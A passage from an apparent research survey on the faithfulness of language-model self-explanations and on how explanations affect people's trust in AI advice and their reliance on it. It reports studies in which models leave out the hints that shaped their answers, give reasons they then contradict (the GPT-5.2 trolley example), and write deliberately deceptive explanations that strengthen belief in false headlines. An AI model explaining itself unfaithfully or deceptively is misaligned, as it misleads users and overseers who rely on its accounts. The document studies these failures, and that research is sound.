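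Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) found that models often used a hint without mentioning it when it simply stated the answer, but were more likely to acknowledge one written as an equation, perhaps because they had to work through it. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. His own hints were all wrong, so the fairly high acknowledgement rates he found might not hold for helpful hints.

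Some of the answers may also have switched for reasons unrelated to what the added sentence said. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that even removing a comma can change a model's output.

### Predicting the next answer

Hint experiments are designed to find failures, and they stop working once the hints no longer change models' answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead measured how much a model's explanation of one case would help people predict what it will do in another, using language models in place of people. The example of the refused applicant's brother raised a similar question.

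They took descriptions of real cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and employees who might leave their jobs. A model answered a yes-or-no question about one case and explained its answer. A second model, the predictor, saw the case and the answer, and had to guess what the first model would say about a similar case that differed in at most two features. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The normalised gain is

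$$\frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

where A is the share of correct guesses. If explanations raise the share from 70 to 79 per cent, the plain gain is 9 points. The most they could have added is 30 points, so the normalised gain is 30 per cent. A score of 1 would mean that the explanations made every guess correct, and a negative score that they did more harm than good.

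Explanations from all 18 models helped the predictors. Averaged over five predictors, the plain gain ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points across models and the normalised gain from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. The result held when Mayne and colleagues changed the prompts or used chains of thought in place of the explanations written for users. No predictor could score perfectly, because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, even a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have scored only 77.8 per cent, compared with the actual score of 35.6 per cent.

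This is good evidence that self-explanations carry information about a model's decision function. On average, readers predict the model's behavior better when they have its explanation than when they have only its answer. The theorems about SHAP would lead one to expect less from a single explanation, but they concern what can be guaranteed for any possible model, not how real models behave on similar cases.

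Some explanations were much worse than average. Depending on the model, about 6 to 15 per cent left all five predictors with the wrong guess. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that, with equal numbers on each side, it followed the principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, even though the same principle required staying on course. Across the income data, however, misleading explanations were linked more to education and occupation than to race or sex, so most of them don't look like attempts to hide a prejudice.

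### Why prediction doesn't settle the process

Claude's explanation that it carries the 1 is false, but someone who believed it would still correctly predict Claude's answer to 47 plus 38. A test that checks only answers therefore couldn't show that the explanation is false.

An explanation might also help just because it is sensible. If the explanation is that a patient's chest pain and age point to heart disease, a predictor may guess better because those factors matter in medicine and most competent models use them. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family of model that had given the same answer.

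| Model family | Normalised gain from its own explanations | Normalised gain from another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations helped the predictors more than another model's did in every family, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But the other model's explanations provided between 88 and 95 per cent of the gain, so a model that knew only the first model's answer could have written most of what helped the predictors.

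The remaining advantage is small but consistent, and a model may not need to observe its own workings to have it. A model that tends to give weight to age will probably do so again when it writes its explanation, much as a person with firm tastes can say what he would like in a new restaurant without examining how his tastes work. The outsiders in the comparison had also seen only one answer, and someone who had studied thousands of the model's answers might do as well as the model.

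### Reports that follow the wording

Some self-explanations describe the model's state rather than its reasons for a decision. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) tested whether such reports stay the same when only the wording around them changes. Four models had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, giving a new reason each time. With each action, they had to rate their distress from 1 to 7. They could also use a tool that had no effect on the task but was described as resetting their "internal processing state" and relieving strain.

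After using the tool, the models lowered their ratings by an average of 1.17 points, although none of the 200 runs succeeded. A tool with a neutral description had much less effect. Changing the description and the tool's reply separately showed that the description was mainly responsible. In two of the four models, the effect persisted even with instructions to ignore such language and report only on the task.

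The ratings clearly don't track how the task is going. They may still be faithful, because, as Szeider acknowledges, the description might have changed something inside the models that the ratings accurately reflected. The experiment shows that a model's account of itself can readily follow the words it has just read, but it provides little evidence about the reasons a model gives for refusing a loan.

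### Counterfactuals a model writes for itself

A model can also explain a decision by writing a counterfactual, which is as easy to check as any other counterfactual. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models classify texts, such as film reviews, and then edit each text as little as possible so that their own answer would change. The researchers then gave the edited text back to the same model and counted the counterfactual as faithful if the answer changed.

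Larger models did much better. With each doubling in size, the share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points, and larger models were also more likely to edit the words that people had marked as important. This is encouraging, but part of the improvement may come from greater skill at writing reviews. A model that can write a clearly negative review can change its own classification without being able to identify why it classified the original as positive, and the edited review would probably change other models' classifications too.

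In one variation, the models first had to identify the reason for their answer and then edit the text accordingly. Their edits became smaller and agreed more with human judgement, but changed the models' answers less reliably. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that the edits reflected the structure of the prompt more than the models' actual decisions.

### Training for faithfulness

If models learn to explain by imitating people, developers could try rewarding them instead for explanations that reflect what affects their answers. Cheah and colleagues inserted a word into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. In one of their examples, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model says he wants to be helpful. If the question says Jordan *secretly* stayed late, the model might answer that he wants to take the credit. The explanation should mention "secretly"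 if adding the word changed the answer, and leave it out otherwise.

| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| The word changed the answer | Reward | No reward |
| The word didn't change the answer | No reward | Reward |

The second row matters because a model that only had to mention influential words could succeed by mentioning everything. The researchers also balanced the data so that always or never mentioning the word would earn a reward only half the time.

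The score was the correlation between a word's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation. The untrained models scored close to zero. After training with this reward, Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.536 and Qwen3 8B reached 0.404 on inserted words. A simpler kind of training taught the models to answer yes or no when asked whether a word had changed their answer, and their scores were similar. Those models could apparently detect a word's influence, but they still failed to mention the word when they explained themselves.

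What the models learned didn't carry over well to other kinds of influence. After training on inserted words, Llama scored only 0.178 on hints about what the user believed, and Qwen showed no such transfer. A bank could therefore train a model to disclose the effect of one factor and still get unfaithful letters about the others.

Part of the improvement in the scores could have come from changes in the model's decisions rather than its explanations, as Cheah and colleagues acknowledge. They identified the influential words by testing the model before training and kept those labels throughout, but training may have moved the model's decisions towards the old labels. They propose retesting each word's influence as training proceeds.

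### Does a model have privileged access?

Privileged access is a way of knowing one's own states that other people don't have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains it with the example of hunger, which a person can usually recognize without observing her own behavior. If language models had privileged access, their self-explanations could contain information that no outside method could get from their answers.

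A language model's correct report about itself isn't enough to show that it has access to its own internal state. In one experiment, a model wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Critics showed that the model could infer this from the sentence, as any reader could, because a very strange sentence suggests a high temperature.

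*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the evidence from other behavioural tests is mixed. Models trained to predict their own behaviour have done better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) adds that training a model to explain itself takes significantly less data than training another model to explain it. But when researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical, a model's answers matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

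A more direct approach is to change something inside the model and see whether its report changes. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) sets four conditions for introspection. The report must be accurate. It must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. The state must influence the report internally, not through the model reading its own earlier output. The model must also represent that it is in that state, and not just output a word that the state makes likely.

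Lindsey recorded a model's activations for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added them to its activations during an unrelated conversation. He then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best injection strength and layer, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, before they had written anything that could have given it away. In another experiment, he put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply. The model normally said the word was an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations, the model said it had meant to write the word. This is a little like the people who defended photographs they had never chosen.

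These results show that a report can depend on a model's internal state, but that such reports are unreliable, since the models missed most injections even under favourable conditions. Lindsey warns that even when a report names the right concept, the rest of it may be invented. He offers only indirect evidence for the fourth condition.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the models may be detecting only that something is unusual. They added a condition in which the prompt pushed a model towards a concept without any change to its activations. Four open models often reported these cases as injections, even when the instructions explained the difference. The researchers couldn't repeat the test on Lindsey's models, which are not available outside Anthropic. Lindsey did find that his models could copy out a sentence while naming a concept injected at the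 same point, so they could distinguish the text from the injected concept to some extent.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments that seemed to show introspection, in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had calculated from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did just as well as the models. When the labels were unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models did little better than always guessing the most common label.

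Lindsey's results cannot meet their standard. A simple program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large would often be right without monitoring itself in any interesting sense. They therefore want evidence of a separate process inside the model that represents its other processes. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) takes a step toward such evidence. It changes the model's activations while keeping the visible text the same, and examines only the first token of the reply, so that the model has no earlier words of its own to read.

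Whether a model introspects in this strong sense matters a great deal for the study of minds, but less for the applicant. She could rely on a simple mechanism if it consistently gave the true cause of her refusal. She needs evidence that the letter changes when the cause changes, and that it identifies that cause better than an outsider could with the same application and a record of the model's past decisions.

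Even accurate access to its own activations might not let a model answer the loan applicant's question. Its report that her postcode was active in its calculations could be correct without showing whether she would have got the loan at another address.

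## Whether explanations raise trust

Many developers add explanations to a system because they expect people to trust it more. The American defence research agency DARPA set a more demanding goal for the explainable AI programme it launched in 2016, which was for users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems (quoted in Atf and Lewis, 2025, *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*). A bank can use a short questionnaire to find out whether explanations make its loan officers trust its model more, but to judge whether that trust is appropriate, it also needs to know how good the model is.

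### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, such as a loan officer's confidence in her bank's model. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how far they agree with statements about the model. Reliance is behavior, mainly whether the loan officer follows the model's advice or overrules it. It can also be a matter of degree. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, had people rate job applicants with the help of a system and measured how close their ratings were to the system's. Trustworthiness is a property of the system itself and doesn't depend on whether anyone trusts it.

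A person's trust in a system doesn't always match her reliance on it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that someone may trust a system highly just because it agrees with her, and that someone who doesn't trust a system may still have to rely on it. They define appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly.

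More trust helps only if the system deserves it. Suppose a loan officer is right in 75 per cent of cases on her own. She follows a model's advice in half of her cases, and she can't tell its good advice from its bad advice. An explanation then raises her trust, and she follows the model in 90 per cent of cases. If the model is right 95 per cent of the time, her accuracy rises from 85 to 93 per cent. If it is right only 60 per cent of the time, her accuracy falls from 67.5 to 61.5 per cent. Extra trust can do more harm if the system is dishonest. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that these deceptive systems can also strengthen people's belief in misinformation.

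It is also unclear what trust in a model means. Lipton asks whether it is simply confidence that the model will perform well. If so, good test results should be enough, and explanations would serve no purpose. Trust could instead mean feeling at ease with a model one understands, even if the understanding has no practical use. Or it could mean confidence that the model will do well at what people really want, which may differ from what its developers trained it to do. Lipton gives the example of a crime-forecasting model that helps police chiefs decide where to send officers. The chiefs might trust its forecasts but not trust it to allow for racial bias in the data, or for the effect of its forecasts on which neighbourhoods the police watch.

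Lipton also considers trust as comfort with handing over control, which depends on which cases a model gets right as well as how many. Two models might each be wrong about one loan applicant in ten. The bank loses nothing by letting the first decide if its mistakes are on applicants whom loan officers would also misjudge. But if the second fails on cases that any loan officer would get right, someone should keep checking its decisions. A single trust score can't show whether a loan officer knows which kind of model she has.

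### Ninety studies combined

Atf and Lewis searched three databases for studies of explainability and trust from 2017 to 2024. They found 1,305 results and kept the 90 studies that met their statistical requirements. They estimated a combined correlation between explainability and trust of 0.196 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218), using a random-effects model, which allows the true correlation to differ between studies. Later in the paper, the figure is 0.194. The correlation is weak on the scale that the paper uses, although the abstract calls it moderate.

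Squaring the correlation gives about 0.04, so differences in explainability are associated with roughly 4 per cent of the variation in trust. If half the participants in an experiment got explanations, a correlation of this size would mean that a random participant who got one would report more trust than a random participant who didn't about 61 per cent of the time. With no effect, the figure would be 50 per cent.

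The confidence interval for the average correlation is narrow, but results vary widely between studies. Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78 per cent of this variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. The spread they report implies that the true correlation in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.38. Results also vary among experiments outside the review. *I think you need help! Here's why* (2024), which tested a system that recognises facial expressions and offers hints, found a gain in trust about three times the average. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) found no significant difference in trust between warning labels with and without an explanation.

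Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires. A person who likes a system may rate it highly for both explainability and trustworthiness, which would produce a correlation even if the explanations had no effect on trust. Atf and Lewis do not report separate results for experiments that gave explanations to only some participants, so their figure can't show how much trust the explanations caused.

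It also can't show that explanations make trust more accurate, meaning higher for good systems than for bad ones, because the combined correlation doesn't account for how good each system was. Atf and Lewis deliberately include both "trust empowerment", where people get all the relevant information and decide for themselves, and "trust enforcement", where someone selects information to win them over. The bank did the second when it blamed the second applicant's repayments and left out his postcode. If that letter raised his trust in the bank, it would strengthen the correlation as much as an honest letter would.

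### Reasons with nothing in them

Researchers can test whether an explanation's content raises trust by comparing the explanation with a placebo, a sentence that has the form of a reason but gives no information. If both raise trust equally, the gain can't come from the information in the real explanation.

The idea comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), in which an experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a university copying machine and asked to go first. Some heard no reason, some heard the real reason "because I'm in a rush", and some heard "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone who wants to use a copier. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and big if the experimenter had more.

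| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a big favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when the favour was big. Langer and colleagues concluded that people often respond to the form of a request out of habit and start to think about its content when more is at stake.

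Popular accounts tend to leave out the big favours and report that any reason will do. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) criticises this in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* and points out how little data there was. Across small and big favours combined, 37.5 per cent of people agreed when given no reason and 50 per cent when given the empty one. This difference has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so it could easily be due to chance. The effect for small favours alone is larger, but there were only 15 people in each group.

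Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, did not reproduce the result in a partial replication with different wordings. People were less willing to give way to someone who didn't want to wait than to someone who felt really sick, so they were evidently listening to the reasons. Langer and colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not", a much weaker claim than the one that made the study famous.

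Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, applied the test to software. Thirty people used a phone app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. A third saw no explanations, a third saw empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm," and the rest read that the algorithm used the details to work out how many calories and nutrients the mother needed.

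Only 2 of the 10 people who saw no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with 9 of the 10 who saw empty explanations and all 10 who saw real ones. Eight of the 10 who saw empty explanations also agreed that these made the algorithm's workings more understandable. The app recommended a salad for lunch, although the mother disliked salad. Four people in each group with explanations chose the salad, but nobody in the group without them did.

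Each group had ten people, so Eiband and colleagues rightly treat these results as a reason for larger studies. The comparison is also flawed because the empty explanation for the salad promised people that they would "reach the best result with the recommendation", and that promise might persuade someone whether or not it looks like a reason. Even the real explanations described an algorithm that did not exist, because the researchers had scripted the app's recommendations in advance.

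Their suggestion to compare explanations with empty ones, and not only with no explanation, is still a good one, but few researchers have followed it. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews some later studies, which had mixed results. In one, people agreed with an AI classifier much more often when given empty explanations than when given none. In another, empty explanations increased trust when people thought they came from a human, but not when people thought they came from a machine. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) found that adding text raised confidence in a forecast, whatever the text contained. But their readers were two language models standing in for people, so the result may not hold for humans.

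Some evidence suggests that people respond to the content of explanations when they can compare them. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) asked people to rank a language model's responses, and they reported less trust in those whose explanations were deliberately unfaithful. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) report in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that this difference disappeared when people saw each response alone. A refused applicant likewise has nothing to compare, because she gets only one letter.

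### Saying one thing and doing another

An explanation can make people say they trust a system more without making them follow its advice more often. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) studied "bogus explanations", which sound plausible but have no connection to how the system works. Eighty people listened to clips of ten old Eurovision songs, read the lyrics, and guessed whether each song had come first or last. They then saw the predictions of a supposed AI, which was right half the time, and could change their answers. For half of the participants, each prediction came with a paragraph that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

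People who saw these paragraphs gave the AI a median trust score of −0.22, on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with −0.55 for the others. But only 7 of them ever switched to the AI's answer, compared with 10 of those who saw no explanations. They were also more doubtful that it could predict the next winner. Some paragraphs praised a singer's delivery, which the AI could not have known about because it had only the lyrics and a few facts about the song. None of the participants pointed this out.

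These differences are small. Only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire, and none of the differences in trust or switching was statistically significant. Both groups switched their answers, on average, on 8 per cent of the occasions when the AI disagreed. The study therefore shows that reported trust and behaviour can diverge, but not that bogus explanations reliably make people follow advice less. The participants had also committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which may have made them reluctant to change it. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Not All Trust is the Same* (2026), compared this procedure with one in which people see the advice immediately. Lukassen and colleagues cite it as further evidence that reported trust and reliance diverge.

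*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that people who used the most accurate of three classifiers reported similar trust whether its explanations were truthful or random, but followed its recommendations more often when the explanations were truthful. This suggests that people were responding to faithfulness, which a questionnaire alone would not have shown.

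Other experiments measure behaviour directly. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactual explanations that give a range of values instead of a single one. People relied on the AI more when given these explanations than when given none, but only when they could see all the features of the case. When the researchers hid important features, people relied on the AI most of the time whether or not they got an explanation, presumably because they had little other information.

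People who rely on answers more don't necessarily rely on the right ones. Palod and colleagues gave people answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, half of them wrong. Participants accepted 66.0 per cent of the answers that came with an explanation written afterwards to defend them, and 57.3 per cent of those without an explanation. This rise alone doesn't show whether the explanations helped participants or led them to accept wrong answers.

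### Understanding and trust

A common argument is that explanations raise trust by helping people understand a system. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) supports this argument. Explanations written by a language model raised both perceived understanding and perceived trust, and the gain in perceived understanding accounted for nearly all the gain in trust. However, the study measured how well people felt they understood the system, and in Eiband's study most people felt that empty sentences had helped them understand the algorithm.

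Trust can also rise without this feeling. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people reported more trust in an optimisation program when it came with explanations, whether these were pictures, rules or ordinary language. They rated the program as more reliable and familiar, but not consistently as more understandable or predictable.

Better understanding does not always bring trust. *Digital Contact Tracing* (2025) explained to 46 people how an app traces the contacts of infected people. More than half said they understood it better afterwards, but how well they understood the explanation had no apparent relation to whether they would trust the app. The sample was small, and the app was ordinary software, not a trained model. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) found that people thought a system was more predictable with saliency explanations than with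 bar charts, but they trusted it less with saliency explanations than with either bar charts or no explanation.

A fall in trust may mean that an explanation has worked. When LIME showed students that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow, most of those who had trusted the classifier rightly stopped doing so. But explanations can also lower trust in an accurate system. In the 2019 experiment with three classifiers, they lowered reported trust in the most accurate one and made no difference to trust in the least accurate one. The paper suggests that people expect even an algorithm to reason like a human, and that an explanation can disappoint them by showing that it doesn't. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) similarly found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little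 sense to them. Still, people can be right to distrust a model because of an odd explanation, since the model may have learned a quirk in the data, as the newsgroup classifier did when it relied on the word "Posting".

### Clinicians

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, 2024) screened 778 articles and found ten that measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust. Trust increased in five studies and didn't change in three. In the other two, it could rise or fall depending on the explanation. The search ended in March 2023, and every study had at least a moderate risk of bias.

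A count like this gives a study of two doctors the same weight as a study of 295. The larger study, a survey in Taiwan, found that doctors who considered AI's results explainable were more willing to trust and use it, which is again a link between two opinions. In a study of pathologists, 70 per cent agreed that explanations had increased their trust and about 10 per cent disagreed. But people can be poor judges of what has influenced them, like the shoppers who denied that a stocking's position had affected their choice.

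Two studies by one team examined how clinicians use explanations. In the first, which used interviews, some doctors and pharmacists skipped explanations because they were too long, slowed down the decision or seemed redundant. Others used them only to confirm what they already thought. The second study, with 41 participants, found that clinicians understood counterfactuals and examples of similar cases better than other kinds of explanation, but these didn't make them think the system was more competent. Clinicians were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, although the explanations didn't help them recognise wrong recommendations.

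Explanations can also be useful without affecting trust. In a study of 223 doctors, some saw chest X-rays with marks showing the basis for the advice they received. Doctors who were not radiologists made more accurate diagnoses with the marks, but were no more confident in their diagnoses.

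## Whether explanations help people notice wrong answers

A loan officer who sees a model's advice can follow it or reject it, and the advice can be right or wrong. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, sort the four possible outcomes like this:

| | The officer follows the advice | The officer rejects the advice |
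|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| The advice is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Suppose a model advises a loan officer on 100 applications and gives the right advice on 80 of them. A good explanation would make her follow more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice. A study that only counts how often she agrees with the model can't show whether this has happened.

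| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | All advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 60 | 8 | 68 | 72 |
| With explanations | 68 | 16 | 84 | 72 |

Explanations have made the officer agree with the model in 16 more cases, but her decisions are correct no more often than before. She follows the model's correct advice in 8 more cases and its wrong advice in 8 more, so she now catches 4 of its 20 mistakes, down from 12.

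For any yes-or-no decision, the change in accuracy is

$$p\,\Delta a - (1-p)\,\Delta b$$

where p is the share of the advice that is right, Δa is the rise in the share of right advice that people follow, and Δb is the rise in the share of wrong advice that they follow. Here it is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 percentage points, which is zero. If the model had been right more often, the same changes in her behaviour would have raised her accuracy, even though she had become worse at noticing its mistakes. Vasconcelos and colleagues make a related point about studies in which the AI is more accurate than the people it advises. Better decisions in those studies may only mean that people deferred to the AI more.

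### The average effect on accuracy

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people classified cases, some with help from an AI. Because the tasks differed, Haag compared groups using the standardised difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a standardised difference of 0.5 means a gap of 5 points.

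People who received AI advice with explanations did better than people who received no advice, by a standardised difference of 0.52 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76). Their advantage over people who received advice without explanations was only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16). For the officers, these differences would be gains of about 5 points and just under 1 point. A difference of 0.09 means that a random person with explained advice would outscore a random person with unexplained advice about 52.5 per cent of the time.

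Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Explanations added 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, but only 0.05 in those with a low risk, which was not statistically significant. When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the overall figure fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant. The kind of explanation made no clear difference. The estimates were 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but the differences between them could be due to chance.

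An average close to zero could mean that explanations have no effect, or that they improve decisions when the AI is right and worsen them when it is wrong. Haag's measure counts all correct decisions together, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities. He also excluded experiments in which people had to predict a model's output, and those in which explanations came after a task to help with the next one. His results therefore apply to decisions people make with an explanation in front of them, and provide little evidence about whether explanations teach people anything.

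### More agreement with right and wrong answers

In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) looked at right and wrong AI advice separately. They used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so people couldn't do well simply by deferring. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations made people rely more on the AI whether it was right or wrong, and didn't improve decisions more than predictions alone did. This was true even of explanations written by humans.

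Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, found the same pattern among 257 medical students in China. Each student read 15 cases and chose among five drugs by dividing 100 percentage points between them. Students then saw advice from GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, and could change their division. Some saw only the advice, and others also saw the model's medical reasoning. The students' payment depended on how much weight they gave the correct drug. GPT-4o was right in 73.4 per cent of cases, and the students had scored 61.7 per cent on similar questions beforehand.

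When the advice was right, explanations raised the weight on the correct drug by 6.3 points. When it was wrong, which is when a doctor's own judgement is most needed, they lowered that weight by 4.9 points and also made the students more certain of their answers. Since the advice was usually right, the net effect was a gain of about 3.3 points. If both effects stayed the same size, explanations would do more good than harm for any AI that was right more than about 44 per cent of the time.

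Khanna and colleagues think this happens because a language model writes equally convincing explanations for right and wrong answers, while readers take a convincing explanation as a sign that the answer is right. Their mathematical model assumes that the explanations are equally convincing, and the results fit the model. Explanations of wrong advice did more harm when students saw the advice as probabilities, such as 70 per cent for one drug and 30 per cent for another, even though this seemed an obvious way to make them more careful. The explanations lowered performance by 6.6 points among these students, compared with 3.1 points among students who saw a single recommendation.

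Correct explanations don't always offset the harm from misleading ones. In a randomised trial with 111 less experienced students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found that misleading explanations significantly lowered accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

### Screening ideas for a competition

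People at work may take more care than students in an experiment, so evidence from a real selection process is useful. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with MIT Solve, which holds competitions for projects with a social purpose. The 228 screeners, 72 of them experts, made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 entries to a health competition should go forward. Some worked alone, some saw recommendations from the language model GPT-4, and some saw the same recommendations with a written rationale.

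Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports results from a later version of the paper. AI recommendations without a rationale improved screeners' decisions. Adding a rationale made screeners comply more often but did not improve their decisions. They were particularly likely to follow advice to reject an entry, so they turned down more entries that an independent expert panel would have kept. According to the paper, the rationales replaced checking with persuasive text, so screeners overruled the AI less often when they should have.

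The size of the harm is less certain than its direction. An earlier version of the paper reported that both kinds of AI advice beat unaided screening. Decisions were also judged against the panel's opinion, since nobody could yet know which projects would succeed, so a screener who disagreed with the panel might have been right. Still, there is no sign that the rationales made people better at overseeing the AI, as they were supposed to.

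### Arguments for and against an answer

If a one-sided explanation persuades people too easily, a developer could also show them the case against the answer. Palod and colleagues included this in their experiment with exam problems. Each of the 125 participants, all high school graduates, judged whether eight of the AI's answers were right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. The researchers chose problems that most participants couldn't solve, because people who can work out the answer themselves don't depend on an explanation.

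| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, participants made more correct judgements with every kind of explanation than with none. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. The summary and the two-sided explanation both raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. The one-sided argument increased acceptance of both, but of right answers by much more. These figures don't really support the paper's conclusion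 that reasoning and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

The differences are also uncertain. Each group had only 25 people, who together judged about 100 right and 100 wrong answers. The 7-point gap between two-sided explanations and no explanation on wrong answers has a standard error of roughly 7 points. The results section reports no significance tests. Two-sided explanations are promising but need a larger study.

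The ratings give better evidence that people can mistake persuasion for understanding. When participants said that the full reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted 86.7 per cent of the answers, although half were wrong, and judged 55.8 per cent correctly. When they said it had not helped, they accepted 35.6 per cent and judged 66.7 per cent correctly. They most often credited the one-sided arguments with showing how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written those arguments after the fact.

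### Explanations written to deceive

None of these systems was designed to mislead people. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* tested the effect of one that was. Its 1,192 participants rated statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw an AI's verdict on each and could then change their ratings. The verdict was wrong about half the time. Some people saw only "This is true" or "This is false", and others also saw a reason that the language model GPT-3 wrote.

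A wrong verdict without a reason raised belief in false news headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive reason raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. Most of the effect therefore came from the verdict, but the reason added substantially to it. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly less affected.

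The researchers had selected the explanations for quality, so careless lies might work less well. Checking facts is also hard, even for experimenters. The paper's example of a deceptive trivia explanation is that a plane's black box is bright orange, which is true. (The figures above are for the headlines.)

When a deceptive explanation's reasons didn't logically support its verdict, participants' belief in false headlines rose by about 0.35 points less than when the reasons did support it. A reader can notice that a reason doesn't support a conclusion without knowing whether either is true. But bad logic made no significant difference for true headlines that the AI called false.

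### When checking is easier than doing the task

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people accept wrong advice partly because checking it is too much work. Someone given an AI's answer can do the task herself, check the answer or accept it. Accepting takes no effort but risks a mistake. An explanation changes her choice only if it makes checking easier.

On this account, many earlier experiments failed because their explanations saved people no effort. Checking an explanation of a reading-comprehension answer takes about as much careful reading as answering the question. If an AI estimates a meal's calories ingredient by ingredient, judging those estimates is about as hard as judging the total. The account might also fit *From Text to Trust* (2025), in which a language model's commentary on every feature of a case did not significantly improve people's decisions.

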